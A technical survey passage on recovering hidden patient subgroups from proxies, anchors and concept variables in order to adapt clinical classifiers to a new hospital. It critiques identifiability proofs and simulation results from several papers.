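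M is usually unknown in practice, as *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* points out. Pearl suggests either measuring Z properly in a subsample of patients, or placing a prior distribution or bounds on the error rates and accepting a range of answers. A hospital that could ask a few hundred patients about their income would probably do better that way than by relying on any of the assumptions below.

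### The rank condition

When M is unknown, what a proxy can reveal about the groups depends on the assumptions we make. Nearly all proxy methods assume that M has full row rank, meaning that no group's row of proxy probabilities is a weighted combination of the other rows. The proxy must therefore have at least as many values as there are groups. A region variable with two values can't separate three income groups, because many different mixes of the three would produce the same proportions of the two regions. The detector in the recorded-group case had to satisfy the same requirement.

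The rank condition rules out useless proxies, but it doesn't choose between useful ones. All three matrices in the table have full rank.

### The anchor condition

Suppose that some patients certainly belong to group 1 and others certainly belong to group 2. The probability that S=1 is 0.2 for the first set and 0.8 for the second. For every other patient, it is a weighted average of these two values, so P(S=1|x) ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the two ends of that range give us M. This assumption is the anchor condition, which requires each hidden group to have some feature values that belong to it with certainty, or nearly so.

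The condition has to apply to the candidate models as well as to the truth. Even if there are anchor patients in both groups, the trivial matrix still fits P(S|x) perfectly. The condition excludes it because, under that matrix, no patient belongs to either group for certain. In effect, the condition selects the tightest matrix that fits, and Prashant and colleagues add a training penalty to their network that is designed to do this.

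If the condition is false, the same rule gives the wrong answer. For example, with posteriors between 0.05 and 0.95, the tightest matrix is (0.23, 0.77), which gives an estimate of 5.6% for group 2's share when the true share is 10%.

The labels could reduce this error. In the basic graph, S is independent of both the features and the label within each group, so the label can serve as one more feature for recovering the groups. Suppose again that the disease rates of 0.9 and 0.2 hold at every x. A patient with a group-2 posterior of 0.95 who does not have the disease belongs to group 2 with probability 0.99. Such patients have S=1 with probability 0.796, which is higher than the matrix (0.23, 0.77) allows. The tightest matrix compatible with the features, labels and proxy together is about (0.207, 0.796), which gives group 2 a share of 9%. Prashant and colleagues' theorem and network use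 only the features and the proxy at this stage.

### How close two fitting models must be

Certainty is a lot to ask, so Prashant and colleagues worked out what happens when anchors are only nearly certain. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. S is independent of X given Z.
2. M has full row rank.
3. For every group, there are some features x for which the group has posterior probability at least η, where η is more than 1/2.

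They call the third assumption weak overlap. Take two models, P and P′, which agree on the joint distribution of X and S and both satisfy all three assumptions. Then there is a way of matching the groups in P to the groups in P′ (written π) such that for every group i

$$\sup_x\big|P(Z=i\mid x)-P'(Z=\pi(i)\mid x)\big|\le O\!\left(\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1}\right)$$

The matching is necessary because the data don't determine which group is number 1. Swapping the rows of M and the two posteriors gives another perfect fit. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, since the adapted classifier sums over all groups, but the method can't identify which group has the lower income.

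The proof has three steps:

1. *Count the groups.* Every vector P(S|x) is an average of the rows of M, so these vectors span a space with at most as many dimensions as there are groups. Under the assumptions it has exactly that many, and both models therefore have the same number of groups, k.
2. *Relate the posteriors.* Both models produce the same P(S|x). Because M has full rank, we can solve for one posterior in terms of the other, P(Z|x) = A P′(Z|x), with the same matrix A for every patient. The columns of A sum to one. The product also has to be a valid probability for the near-certain patients in P′, and this keeps every entry of A between −ρ and 1+ρ, where ρ = (1−η)/(2η−1). Finally, each row needs an entry of at least η, or else P would never give that group a probability of η.
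3. *Show that A nearly renames the groups.* If η is large enough, a column has no room for two entries as large as η. Each row and each column then has exactly one, and the remaining entries are close to zero. A is therefore close to a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of the groups.

The published proof bases the first step on the rank of M alone, which isn't quite enough. If every patient had the same posterior, P(S|x) would never vary and the vectors would span one dimension. The third assumption supplies the missing condition, because a table of posteriors in which each group has its own patient above 1/2 is always invertible.

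When η = 1, ρ is zero and the groups are identifiable exactly, up to their order. For other values the ratio grows quickly:

| η | (1−η)/(2η−1) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 2 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 2 rules nothing out. The O notation also omits a constant that grows with the number of groups. For two groups, the steps of the proof give a constant of 1, so at η = 0.95 the posteriors differ by at most 0.056. For more groups, the same steps give a bound of (1−η) + (k−2)ρ, which at η = 0.95 is 0.22 for five groups and 0.49 for ten. The third step holds only if η exceeds (k+1)/(k+2), which is 0.75 for two groups and 0.92 for ten. Below that threshold, the bound exceeds 1, so any two posteriors satisfy it.

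A small error in the posterior can cause a large error in the group weights. In the running example, η is 0.95, and the tighter matrix changes no patient's posterior by more than 0.05, in line with the theorem. But group 2 is rare, and its share ranges from 5.3% to 10.3% across matrices that satisfy the assumptions at this η. Computing the group's weight involves dividing by this share, so the estimated weight of group 2 at hospital Q could be almost twice its true value.

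### Do more features create anchors?

Prashant and colleagues concede that weak overlap may seem restrictive, but they use a result from causal inference to argue that it is reasonable when there are many features. Researchers who compare treated and untreated people need both kinds of people at every x. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed that this becomes harder to satisfy as the number of covariates grows, because the covariates together come closer to predicting who gets the treatment. The same effect is useful here because the aim is to find patients whose group is obvious.

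The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily data from two distributions can be told apart. If no patient's probability of belonging to group 2 ever exceeds some ceiling below 1, then the ratio of the features' density in group 2 to their density in group 1 is bounded, and so is the KL divergence between the groups. But by the chain rule, that divergence is the sum of what each feature adds, given all the previous features. If every feature adds at least some fixed positive amount, the sum exceeds the bound once there are enough features.

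With two equally common groups and a ceiling of 0.95, the divergence can be at most log 19 = 2.9. If each feature adds 0.1, the ceiling must be exceeded by the 30th feature. Rarer groups take more features. Group 2 in the running example has a starting probability of 10%, so the limit is log 171 = 5.1, which takes 52 features to exceed.

The argument depends on every new feature adding a minimum amount of information about the group beyond what the earlier features provide. This is a much stronger requirement than having many features. The tenth blood test in a patient's file may add almost nothing to what the first nine revealed about income. D'Amour and colleagues describe two common situations in which new features eventually add almost no information. Either only a few of the covariates matter, or the covariates are related to the treatment only through a latent variable. If a medical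 record reflects income only through a patient's occupation, for instance, a thousand more entries may reveal the occupation perfectly and still leave the income group uncertain.

With three or more groups, the conclusion can fail even if every feature adds information. Prashant and colleagues state the result for any number of groups but prove it only for two. Suppose there are three lifestyles, A, B and C, and the features depend on the group only through lifestyle. Group 1 is split evenly between A and B, group 2 between A and C, and group 3 between B and C. As the record gets longer, new features keep separating each pair of groups on average, because a group-1 patient with lifestyle B, for example, looks less and less like anyone in group 2. But if the groups are the same size, a patient with lifestyle A is equally likely to belong to group 1 or group 2. Each of the other lifestyles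 is also shared equally by two groups, so no group's posterior probability ever exceeds 0.5.

Another difficulty is that the theorem only requires patients whose group is nearly certain to exist, however rare. D'Amour and colleagues remark that if a single covariate has a Gaussian distribution in both treatment groups and the distributions differ, the probability of treatment gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 at extreme values. So one mediocre feature can satisfy the anchor condition in theory. Suppose a feature has the same spread in both groups and means one standard deviation apart. If the groups are equally common, 0.7% of group 2 has a posterior above 0.95. If group 2 makes up only 10% of patients, about two in a million of its members do, and no hospital would have enough records to find them.

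### Older forms of the same assumption

Other fields arrived at the anchor condition much earlier, usually while trying to factorise a matrix into two matrices without negative entries. Analysts of hyperspectral images, in which each pixel mixes the light of several materials, called it the pure-pixel assumption, which requires every material to have a pixel that contains only that material. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), Donoho and Stodden named it separability. A matrix is separable if, for each column, some row has its only non-zero entry in that column. If we list the group posteriors with one row per patient, separability is the anchor condition with η = 1.

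*Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) applied the idea to text. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a distribution over words. An anchor word occurs in one topic and practically never in the others, as "soccer" might for sports. Factorising a non-negative matrix is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works, but anchor words make it tractable. The frequency of "soccer" in each document is proportional to the amount of sports in it, so once we know the anchor words we can read off one factor and solve for the other. Anchor patients let us read off M in the same way.

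The assumption is easier to believe for text than for hospital records. Arora and colleagues point out that vocabularies contain thousands or tens of thousands of words, while topic models typically have 50 to 100 topics. They also require each anchor word to have probability at least p within its topic, and the number of documents needed for their guarantee grows as 1/p⁶, so halving p multiplies that number by 64. Prashant and colleagues' theorem has no counterpart to p because it assumes unlimited data.

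A weaker condition is sometimes enough. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the rows of a "sufficiently scattered" matrix must be well spread out and reach every face of the permitted region, but don't have to reach its corners. For patients, this means that each group needs some people who certainly don't belong to it, rather than people who certainly do, and enough variety among the rest. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most datasets don't satisfy separability in both factors, and that the weaker condition on both still gives full identifiability. The weaker condition doesn't help when there are only two groups, because someone who certainly isn't in group 1 must be in group 2 and is therefore an anchor for it.

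For two groups, the closest related work is on mislabelled training data. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, but even laboratory sources produce samples of one contaminated with the other. The noisy label corresponds to our proxy, and the true particle type to our hidden group. They assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, in the sense that the two contamination rates sum to less than 1, which also determines which class is which. They also assume that the two true distributions are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture of the other and something else.

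Blanchard and colleagues proved that for any two different contaminated distributions, exactly one solution satisfies these conditions. This solution, which they call maximally denoised, has the most label noise and the greatest separation between the classes. In the running example, it is the tighter matrix (0.23, 0.77). A solution with perfect anchors therefore exists whether or not the real groups have any, so with two groups, a good fit to the features and the proxy is not evidence that the anchor condition holds.

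Katz-Samuels and colleagues extended mutual irreducibility to more than two groups. Their condition is the same as separability for discrete data but weaker for continuous data, where every feature value may occur in every group as long as some regions come arbitrarily close to belonging to one group alone.

### Using several hospitals in place of a proxy

In Prashant and colleagues' variant with several training hospitals, only one of which has labels, the hospital D takes the place of the proxy. Suppose we pool equal numbers of patients from hospital P, where group 2 makes up 10%, and hospital R, where it makes up 40%. In the pooled data, 80% of group-2 patients come from R, but only 40% of group-1 patients do. The name of the hospital therefore carries noisy information about the group, exactly like a proxy with the matrix (0.4, 0.8), and

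$$P(D=d\mid x)=\sum_z P(D=d\mid z)\,P(z\mid x)$$

is the same factorisation as before.

The theorem also applies here, under the same conditions. There must be at least as many hospitals as groups, and the hospitals' mixes must be linearly independent. Prashant and colleagues also require that no two domains have the same mix. With three groups, that requirement isn't enough by itself, because the third hospital's mix could be the average of the first two. Linear independence excludes that case.

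A more serious risk is that hospitals differ in more than their mix of groups. D must be independent of X given Z, so patients in the same group must have the same distribution of X at every hospital. If hospital R codes emergency visits differently, a model can identify its patients from the coding alone, and the factorisation will treat that difference as information about the hidden group. A proxy recorded within one hospital avoids this particular problem.

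Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, used domains in this way to discover classes without any labels. Here the hidden variable is the label itself. The method assumes that inputs which become more or less common together across domains probably belong to the same class. Similarly, someone who noticed that caterpillars are abundant wherever butterflies are abundant might conclude that they are the same animals, although they look nothing alike. The problem is formally identical to topic modelling, with domains as documents, inputs as words and classes as topics.

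Words are discrete, but images and most patient records are not, and a given record may never occur twice. Roberts and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the domain from the input. All inputs that certainly belong to a given class have the same P(D|x), however different they look, so the model maps them to a single point. The method clusters the model's outputs, counts how often each cluster occurs in each domain, factorises that table, and uses the result to compute class probabilities for each input. Unlike Prashant and colleagues, Roberts and colleagues require the anchor region of each class to have at least some minimum probability.

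They tested the method on CIFAR-20, a set of images in 20 classes, which they divided into 20 artificial domains. The comparison is SCAN, which groups images by visual similarity. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the class frequencies differed between domains:

| Differences between domains | Roberts and colleagues | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 81% | 45% |
| Medium | 58% | 43% |
| Small | 36% | 44% |

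Their network started from SCAN's pretrained weights. When it started from random weights, it reached only 55%, 34% and 20%. On photographs of two species of butterflies and moths, including caterpillars, SCAN was right 59% of the time, not much better than chance. The domain method reached 95% when the two domains differed strongly, but 68% when they were more alike.

These experiments favoured the method in several ways. Roberts and colleagues constructed the domains so that only the class frequencies differed, and they supplied the number of classes. The anchor condition was also met almost automatically, because almost every picture in CIFAR-20 shows one recognisable kind of object. A medical record rarely shows a patient's income group as clearly.

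## How does a second auxiliary variable make the groups recoverable?

The anchor condition singles out one factorisation by assuming that some patients' groups are obvious. A second auxiliary variable can also single out one factorisation, without needing any such patients. If three variables are independent within each group, their table can usually be factorised by group in only one way, while a table of two such variables can be factorised in many.

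### Why three variables succeed where two fail

With two groups and two binary variables, there are five unknown numbers: the share of group 2, and each variable's probability in each group. The two-by-two table of the variables supplies only three. A third binary variable brings the unknowns to seven, and the table of all three variables also supplies seven numbers.

A table with at least as many numbers as there are unknowns doesn't guarantee that the unknowns can be recovered. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, describe a case with three groups and four binary variables, where there are 14 unknowns and the table supplies 15 numbers. But the tables this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of values for the unknowns fit the same table.

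A theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 gives a condition that is enough. For k groups and three variables that are independent within each group, the table determines everything, up to the order of the groups, if

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2k+2$$

Here I_j, the Kruskal rank, is the largest number such that any I_j groups have linearly independent probabilities for variable j. With two groups the right-hand side is 6, so the condition holds if each of the three variables has different probabilities in the two groups. With four groups it is 10, which can be reached by two proxies with three values each and a label with four values. Both proxies can therefore have fewer values than there are groups if the third variable's Kruskal rank is high enough, as Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025) point out in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*.

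Allman and colleagues extended the theorem to more variables by combining them into three composite ones. If all the variables are binary, 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1 of them are enough for k groups, which is five for four groups and nine for ten. The result assumes that the number of groups is known. It holds generically, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among the possible parameter values. A real population will almost never be an exact exception, but it can be close to one, and then a little sampling noise is enough to make the estimates unreliable.

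The independence assumption is a problem for a classifier because features and labels are usually related within each group. Kuroki and Pearl found a version of the argument that allows for this. They wanted to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome, using two proxies for the hidden confounder. In Guo and colleagues' summary, the two proxies and the outcome need to be independent only among people in the same group who received the same treatment. One of the proxies must also be independent of the treatment within each group.

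### The graph with a concept

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues applied this result to prediction by replacing the treatment with a concept C and using the features X as the second proxy. In their graph, arrows run from Z to X, C, Y and S, and the features affect the label only through the concept, X → C → Y. At a hospital, X could be the raw record, such as temperature and blood cultures, and C could be the doctor's summary of whether there is an infection and how far it has spread. Y would be the diagnosis, and S would be the region where the patient lives.

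The graph implies two conditional independences. As before, S is independent of X, C and Y given Z. Y is also independent of X given Z and C, so once we know a patient's income group and the doctor's summary, the raw record adds no information about the diagnosis.

The training data must contain X, C, Y and S, but the test population only has to supply X. Hospital Q can therefore use the adapted classifier without recording regions or writing summaries. Besides latent shift and the support condition, the method needs the following:

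- X and S each have at least as many values as there are groups, and their probability tables have full rank.
- The label's probability given the concept, P(y|c,z), is different for every group.

The developer also has to decide how many groups there are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest assuming as many groups as S has values, or merging some values of S if there are probably fewer groups.

### Why the eigenvectors reveal the proxy matrix

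Take all the training patients with one concept value c, and suppose there are two groups and X and S are binary. From the data we can fill in two matrices. A describes how X and S occur together among these patients, and B describes how they occur together with one value y of the label, such as having the disease:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&P(S{=}1\mid c)\\P(X{=}1\mid c)&P(X{=}1,S{=}1\mid c)\end{bmatrix}$$

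$$B=\begin{bmatrix}P(y\mid c)&P(y,S{=}1\mid c)\\P(y,X{=}1\mid c)&P(y,X{=}1,S{=}1\mid c)\end{bmatrix}$$

Each entry is a sum over the hidden groups. Because X, S and Y are independent given Z and C, both matrices split into the same factors, except that B has one more:

$$A=R^{\top}DV,\qquad B=R^{\top}D\Lambda V$$

V has a row (1, P(S=1|z)) for each group, so it contains the same information as the proxy matrix M. R has rows (1, P(X=1|c,z)). D is a diagonal matrix of the group shares P(z|c), and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the disease rates P(y|c,z). Multiplying B by the inverse of A removes R and D:

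$$A^{-1}B=V^{-1}\Lambda V\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V\,(A^{-1}B)=\Lambda V$$

Multiplying a row of V by A⁻¹B therefore returns the same row, scaled by that group's disease rate. A vector that a matrix only scales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. So the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are the groups' disease rates, and its row eigenvectors are the rows of V. Eigenvectors can have any length, but every row of V starts with 1, which fixes the scale.

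Suppose that 20% of the patients with concept value c belong to group 2. As in the running example, S=1 has probability 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2, and the disease rates are 0.9 and 0.2. Let X=1 have probability 0.3 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2 among these patients. The hospital sees none of these numbers, but with enough data it sees

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.32\\0.40&0.176\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}0.76&0.176\\0.248&0.0688\end{bmatrix},\quad A^{-1}B=\begin{bmatrix}1.133&0.187\\-1.167&-0.033\end{bmatrix}$$

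The last matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying (1, 0.2) by it gives (0.9, 0.18), which is 0.9 times (1, 0.2). Multiplying (1, 0.8) by it gives (0.2, 0.16), which is 0.2 times (1, 0.8). The second entries of these eigenvectors, 0.2 and 0.8, are the probabilities of S=1 in the two groups.

The label excludes the trivial matrix, which treats the proxy S as the group. If S were the group, the disease rate among patients with S=1 and this concept value would not depend on X. But the rate is 39% for those with X=1 and 74% for those with X=0, because the patients with X=1 more often belong to group 2.

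If both groups had the same disease rate r at this concept value, A⁻¹B would be r times the identity matrix. Every vector would then be an eigenvector, so the calculation could not distinguish the groups. The rates need to differ only for the one pair of values y and c used in the calculation, because P(S|Z) is the same for every pair.

A must also be invertible. In the two-group case, its determinant is the covariance between X=1 and S=1 among patients with the same concept value, so the features and the proxy must be correlated among those patients. Miao and colleagues note that researchers can check this kind of condition in the data because it involves only recorded variables.

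The determinant in the example is only 0.048, and computing the inverse means dividing by it. Suppose sampling noise raises the last entry of B from 0.069 to 0.074 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The estimated probabilities of S=1 then become 0.18 and 0.73. With 1,000 patients at this concept value, the standard error of that entry is 0.8 percentage points, so an error this large would be common.

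Economists developed the same technique for survey errors. *Identification and estimation of nonlinear models with misclassification error using instrumental variables* (Hu, 2008) stud ​ies discrete variables that people may misreport, and finds the unique solution by diagonalising a matrix of observed probabilities. *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (Hu and Schennach, 2008) extends the idea to continuous variables.

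Economists also need to know which eigenvector belongs to which true value. One of Hu's conditions for this is that people are more likely to tell the truth than to misreport. Hu and Schennach assume that the reporting error has a mean, mode or median of zero. A developer who only wants predictions can skip this matching.

### The six steps of the algorithm

Once we have the proxy matrix, the remaining steps consist of solving linear equations. In the running example, suppose X is binary and our patient has X=1. At hospital P, a third of patients have X=1. Group 2 makes up 20% of these patients and 5% of the others.

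1. *Form A and B* from the training data, for a chosen concept value and label value.
2. *Compute the eigenvectors of A⁻¹B* to get the proxy matrix. As above, S=1 has probability 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other.
3. *Compute the group posteriors.* At hospital P, 32% of patients with X=1 and 23% of those with X=0 have S=1. Inverting the proxy matrix turns these figures into group-2 posteriors of 0.20 and 0.05.
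4. *Compute the group weights.* For every x, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) equals the sum of P(z|x)w_z over the groups. At hospital Q, 52% of patients have X=1, so the ratios are 1.556 for X=1 and 0.722 for X=0. Solving the two equations gives weights of 0.444 and 6.
5. *Compute the experts.* Among patients with X=1, the disease rate is 55% for those with S=1 and 86% for those with S=0. By Bayes' rule, group 2 makes up 50% of the former and 5.9% of the latter. The only rates that fit both averages are 0.9 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2.
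6. *Apply the re-weighting formula*, which gives our patient a probability of 0.36.

No patient in this example has a group-2 posterior above 0.20 based on the features, so group 2 has no anchors. The tightest matrix that fits the features and the proxy is (0.23, 0.32), far from the true (0.2, 0.8). The extra information comes from the label and the concept.

The matrix in step 5 has no inverse at anchors. If the features show that a patient certainly belongs to group 1, we cannot learn group 2's disease rate from patients with those features. This does no harm in principle, because the missing expert would get zero weight. We can also avoid the inversion by solving directly for the product of expert and posterior, P(Y,z|x), which is all we need for step 6.

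### Why the concept can't be left out

When we fix the value of the concept C, the three variables X, S and Y are independent within each group. Removing S leaves only two. Without C, the features affect the label directly, so X and Y are no longer independent within a group. Fixing the value of X instead would leave only S and Y. A developer without a concept therefore has the same problem as with a single proxy.

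Adding an arrow from X to Y while keeping C has a similar effect. The disease rate within a group then depends on the features as well as the concept, so B no longer has the factor Λ with a single rate for each group. If the rate in group 1 of the example is 0.8 for patients with X=1 and 0.9 for those with X=0, and nothing else changes, the eigenvalues become 0.91 and 0.2. The estimated probabilities of S=1 become 0.2 and 0.69, instead of 0.2 and 0.8. All of these values are between 0 and 1, so the developer can't tell from them that the estimates are wrong.

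A doctor's summary would probably violate this condition fairly often. If a laboratory result affects the diagnosis but doesn't appear in the summary, there is an arrow from X to Y. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may fail this condition and that the assumptions are typically untestable because the groups are hidden. A partial check is possible, however, because the proxy matrix should be the same at every concept value. A developer with enough data can repeat the first two steps at another value and compare the answers.

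The proxy S must also have no arrows to or from X, C or Y, because any such arrow breaks the first independence. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that recovering the proxy matrix requires this condition. Miao and colleagues showed that if the proxy affects the outcome, P(S|Z) is in general not identifiable, although the causal effect still can be. So adaptation may still be possible when the eigenvector method fails. For example, *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* adapts without a concept if there are enough different training hospitals.

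*Proximal Causal Inference For Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Shpitser and Ogburn, 2026) further extends the eigenvector approach to studies in which the outcome itself is hidden.

### Continuous features and proxies

If X and S are continuous, there are no finite tables to fill in. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace A and B with integral operators, which act on functions of the proxy in the same way that matrices act on vectors. The number of groups is still finite, so each operator is a sum with one term per group. For A, the sum is

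$$\sum_z P(z\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,z)\,p(s\mid z)$$

and for B, each term also contains the factor P(y|c,z). The eigenvectors become eigenfunctions, from which we can recover the density of the proxy in each group.

Instead of the rank condition, they assume that at some concept value any two groups have linearly independent densities of X, and likewise for S. With three or more groups, the proof needs all the densities together to be linearly independent, because one group's density could be a mixture of two others' even if every pair is independent. Recovering the group weights also requires as many feature values as there are groups, with posteriors that form an invertible matrix. These feature values don't have to be anchors.

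Estimating the operators is hard in practice. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call their implementation the spectral method. It approximates each density as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions, and it replaces several of the matrix inversions with least-squares problems that keep the probabilities between 0 and 1 and the group weights non-negative. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider the approach impractical for features with many dimensions.

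### An autoencoder with the graph built in

For such features they instead propose a neural network called a Wasserstein autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. Here the input is a training patient's X, C, Y and S, and the code is one of a fixed number of categories, which stand for the hidden groups. A Wasserstein autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the input well while keeping the overall distribution of codes close to a chosen one. The chosen distribution here is uniform, so the training favours categories of equal size.

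An ordinary decoder could use the code in any way that helps reconstruction, so its categories might have nothing to do with the groups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore split the decoder into four networks that follow the graph. One predicts X from the category, one predicts S from the category, one predicts C from the category and X, and one predicts Y from the category and C. The network for Y never receives X, which enforces the independence that the eigenvector argument relies on.

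The trained encoder assigns a category to every training patient. The developer can then treat these categories as if they were recorded groups, train a group classifier and experts, calibrate both, estimate the weights with black box shift estimation, and re-weight. This procedure does not use eigenvectors. The identifiability theorem justifies it indirectly, because any model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the distribution of X, C, Y and S must give the right prediction.

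The theorem doesn't cover the model fitted in the experiments. That model used ten categories, which would require a proxy with ten values under the theorem's conditions, but the simulated data had two groups and a proxy with only two values. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that more categories worked better, but don't give a reason. The uniform target may partly explain this. The groups made up 10% and 90% of the training data, which two equal categories would fit badly. With ten equal categories, one can represent the smaller group and nine the larger.

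### What the simulations found

All the experiments use simulated data with two groups, in samples of 10,000. The features are two-dimensional, the concept consists of three yes-or-no items, and the label and the proxy are binary. One group makes up 10% of the training population and between 10% and 90% of the test population.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the six-step algorithm on the largest shift, after sorting the features into two clusters to make them discrete. The root-mean-square error of the estimated Q(Y|X) was 0.194 without adaptation, 0.056 with the algorithm, and 0.004 when the probabilities were estimated directly from labelled test cases. This was an easy test, because the algorithm had to estimate Q(Y|X) for only two values of X.

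The earlier comparison with the standard corrections also included the autoencoder. That comparison used the continuous features and the largest shift. Cross-entropy measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, and lower is better.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.686 | 79.7% | 0.398 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 | 92.0% | 0.421 |
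| Label-shift weighting, estimated label frequencies | 0.679 | 58.8% | 0.846 |
| Autoencoder, unstructured decoder | 0.673 | 79.4% | 0.393 |
| Autoencoder, structured decoder | 0.813 | 89.2% | 0.253 |
| Groups visible in training | 0.917 | 93.2% | 0.164 |

The structured autoencoder closed a little over half of the AUROC gap between no adaptation and knowing the groups. The unstructured one closed none of it, which is good evidence that the gain came from the independences in the graph. The structured autoencoder's results varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.037 over ten runs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write that such models are tricky to tune.

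Covariate-shift weighting was more accurate than the autoencoder, even though it ranked patients worse than chance. One label probably dominates the test population, so a model could be accurate by nearly always predicting that label. The autoencoder's better cross-entropy suggests that its probabilities are still more useful.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also varied the noise in the proxy. They generated S by adding standard Gaussian noise to −α or +α, depending on the group, and recording only the sign. With α set to 1, 2 and 3, the proxy therefore matches the group 84%, 98% and 99.9% of the time. At the two lower noise levels (α = 2 and 3), both the autoencoder and the spectral method reversed some of the damage from the shift. The autoencoder did better overall and was less sensitive to noise.

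At the highest noise level, the spectral method did worse than an ordinary classifier with no adaptation. It did about as well as its own unadapted version, so the problem was probably poor estimates of the densities and experts, not just of the weights. It did this poorly even though Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had centred its Gaussian bumps on the true group means, which nobody would know in practice.

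A proxy that is right 84% of the time is also more accurate than most hospitals could expect. The proxy in the running example is right 80% of the time, and a patient's region would probably predict income much less accurately than that. The features were informative too, since someone who knew the distributions could identify the group from X alone 92% of the time if the two groups were equally common. Because the features are Gaussian, the simulations also satisfy the anchor condition. They therefore don't show how well the method works when no patient's group is obvious from the features, which is where it should be most useful.

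## How does the encoder-and-experts method work, and what did its tests show?

A concept that carries all of the features' influence on the label is hard to find in practice. The method of Prashant and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) doesn't need one. It uses either a proxy or data from several training hospitals, together with the anchor condition. A neural network first estimates each patient's group posterior. A second model then learns one expert per group, and the group weights adapt the result to the test population.

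### Finding the groups with an encoder and a matrix

The encoder is a neural network with two hidden layers. It takes a patient's features and outputs k positive numbers that sum to one, φ₁(x), …, φ_k(x), which serve as estimates of the group posterior. The decoder is just the proxy matrix M. Together they predict the distribution of the proxy:

$$\hat P(S=s\mid x)=\sum_z \phi_z(x)\,M_{zs}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and M together so that this prediction matches the proxy readings in the data. The reconstruction loss measures the mismatch. For the patient in the running example, a perfect encoder outputs 0.8 and 0.2. In M, the probability of S=1 is 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2, so the predicted probability of S=1 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

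Using a plain matrix as the decoder enforces the assumption that S is independent of X given Z, because the features can affect the predicted proxy only through the k numbers, and each group contributes the same proxy probabilities for every patient. Prashant and colleagues keep each row of M a valid distribution by forcing it to sum to one and clipping its entries to between 0 and 1.

The encoder never receives a true group label, so the calibration methods that work for recorded groups cannot be used. A developer can check on held-out patients whether the predictions of S are calibrated, but many wrong group posteriors also predict S perfectly, as with the trivial matrix.

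### The variance penalty

To choose among the matrices that fit, Prashant and colleagues add a penalty to the reconstruction loss. If the proxy has n_S values, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{var}}(M)=\max_z\ \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_s\Big(M_{zs}-\frac{1}{n_S}\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the entries within a row, for the row where it is largest. A row in which all proxy values are equally likely has a variance of zero, and a row that puts everything on one value has the largest possible variance. (The formula in the main text subtracts one over the number of groups instead. Because every row sums to one, this changes the penalty only by a constant and has no effect on training.)

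With a binary proxy, the variance of a row is (p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of S=1. In the running example, the trivial matrix (0, 1) has a penalty of 0.25, the true matrix (0.2, 0.8) has 0.09, and the tighter matrix (0.23, 0.77) has 0.073. All three fit the proxy equally well, so minimizing the penalty selects the tighter matrix, which the anchor condition would also select.

The argument for the penalty assumes perfect anchors. If a patient certainly belongs to group i, their proxy distribution is the true row i. Any other model that fits must produce this distribution as an average of its own rows. An average of rows can't have a higher variance than the most variable row, so the other model must have a row whose variance is at least that of the true row i. This holds for every group, so the largest row variance in the true matrix can't exceed the largest in the other model's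 matrix.

The proof in the appendix shows only that no matrix that fits has a smaller penalty than the true matrix, so a wrong matrix may have the same penalty. The main text nevertheless presents the penalty as a way to pick out the true matrix.

### A tie between the true matrix and wrong ones

Suppose S=1 has probability 0.4 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2, and both groups have anchors. P(S=1|x) then ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. A matrix with 0.2 and 0.9 can produce every value in that range, so it fits just as well:

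| | True matrix | Wrong matrix |
|---|---|---|
| P(S=1) in groups 1 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| Row variances | 0.01 and 0.16 | 0.09 and 0.16 |
| Penalty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Group-2 posterior of a patient who is certainly in group 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Group 2's share at hospital P, if the true share is 10% | 10% | 36% |

The penalty depends only on the most extreme row, which is the same in both matrices. Group 1's entry could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the fit or the penalty.

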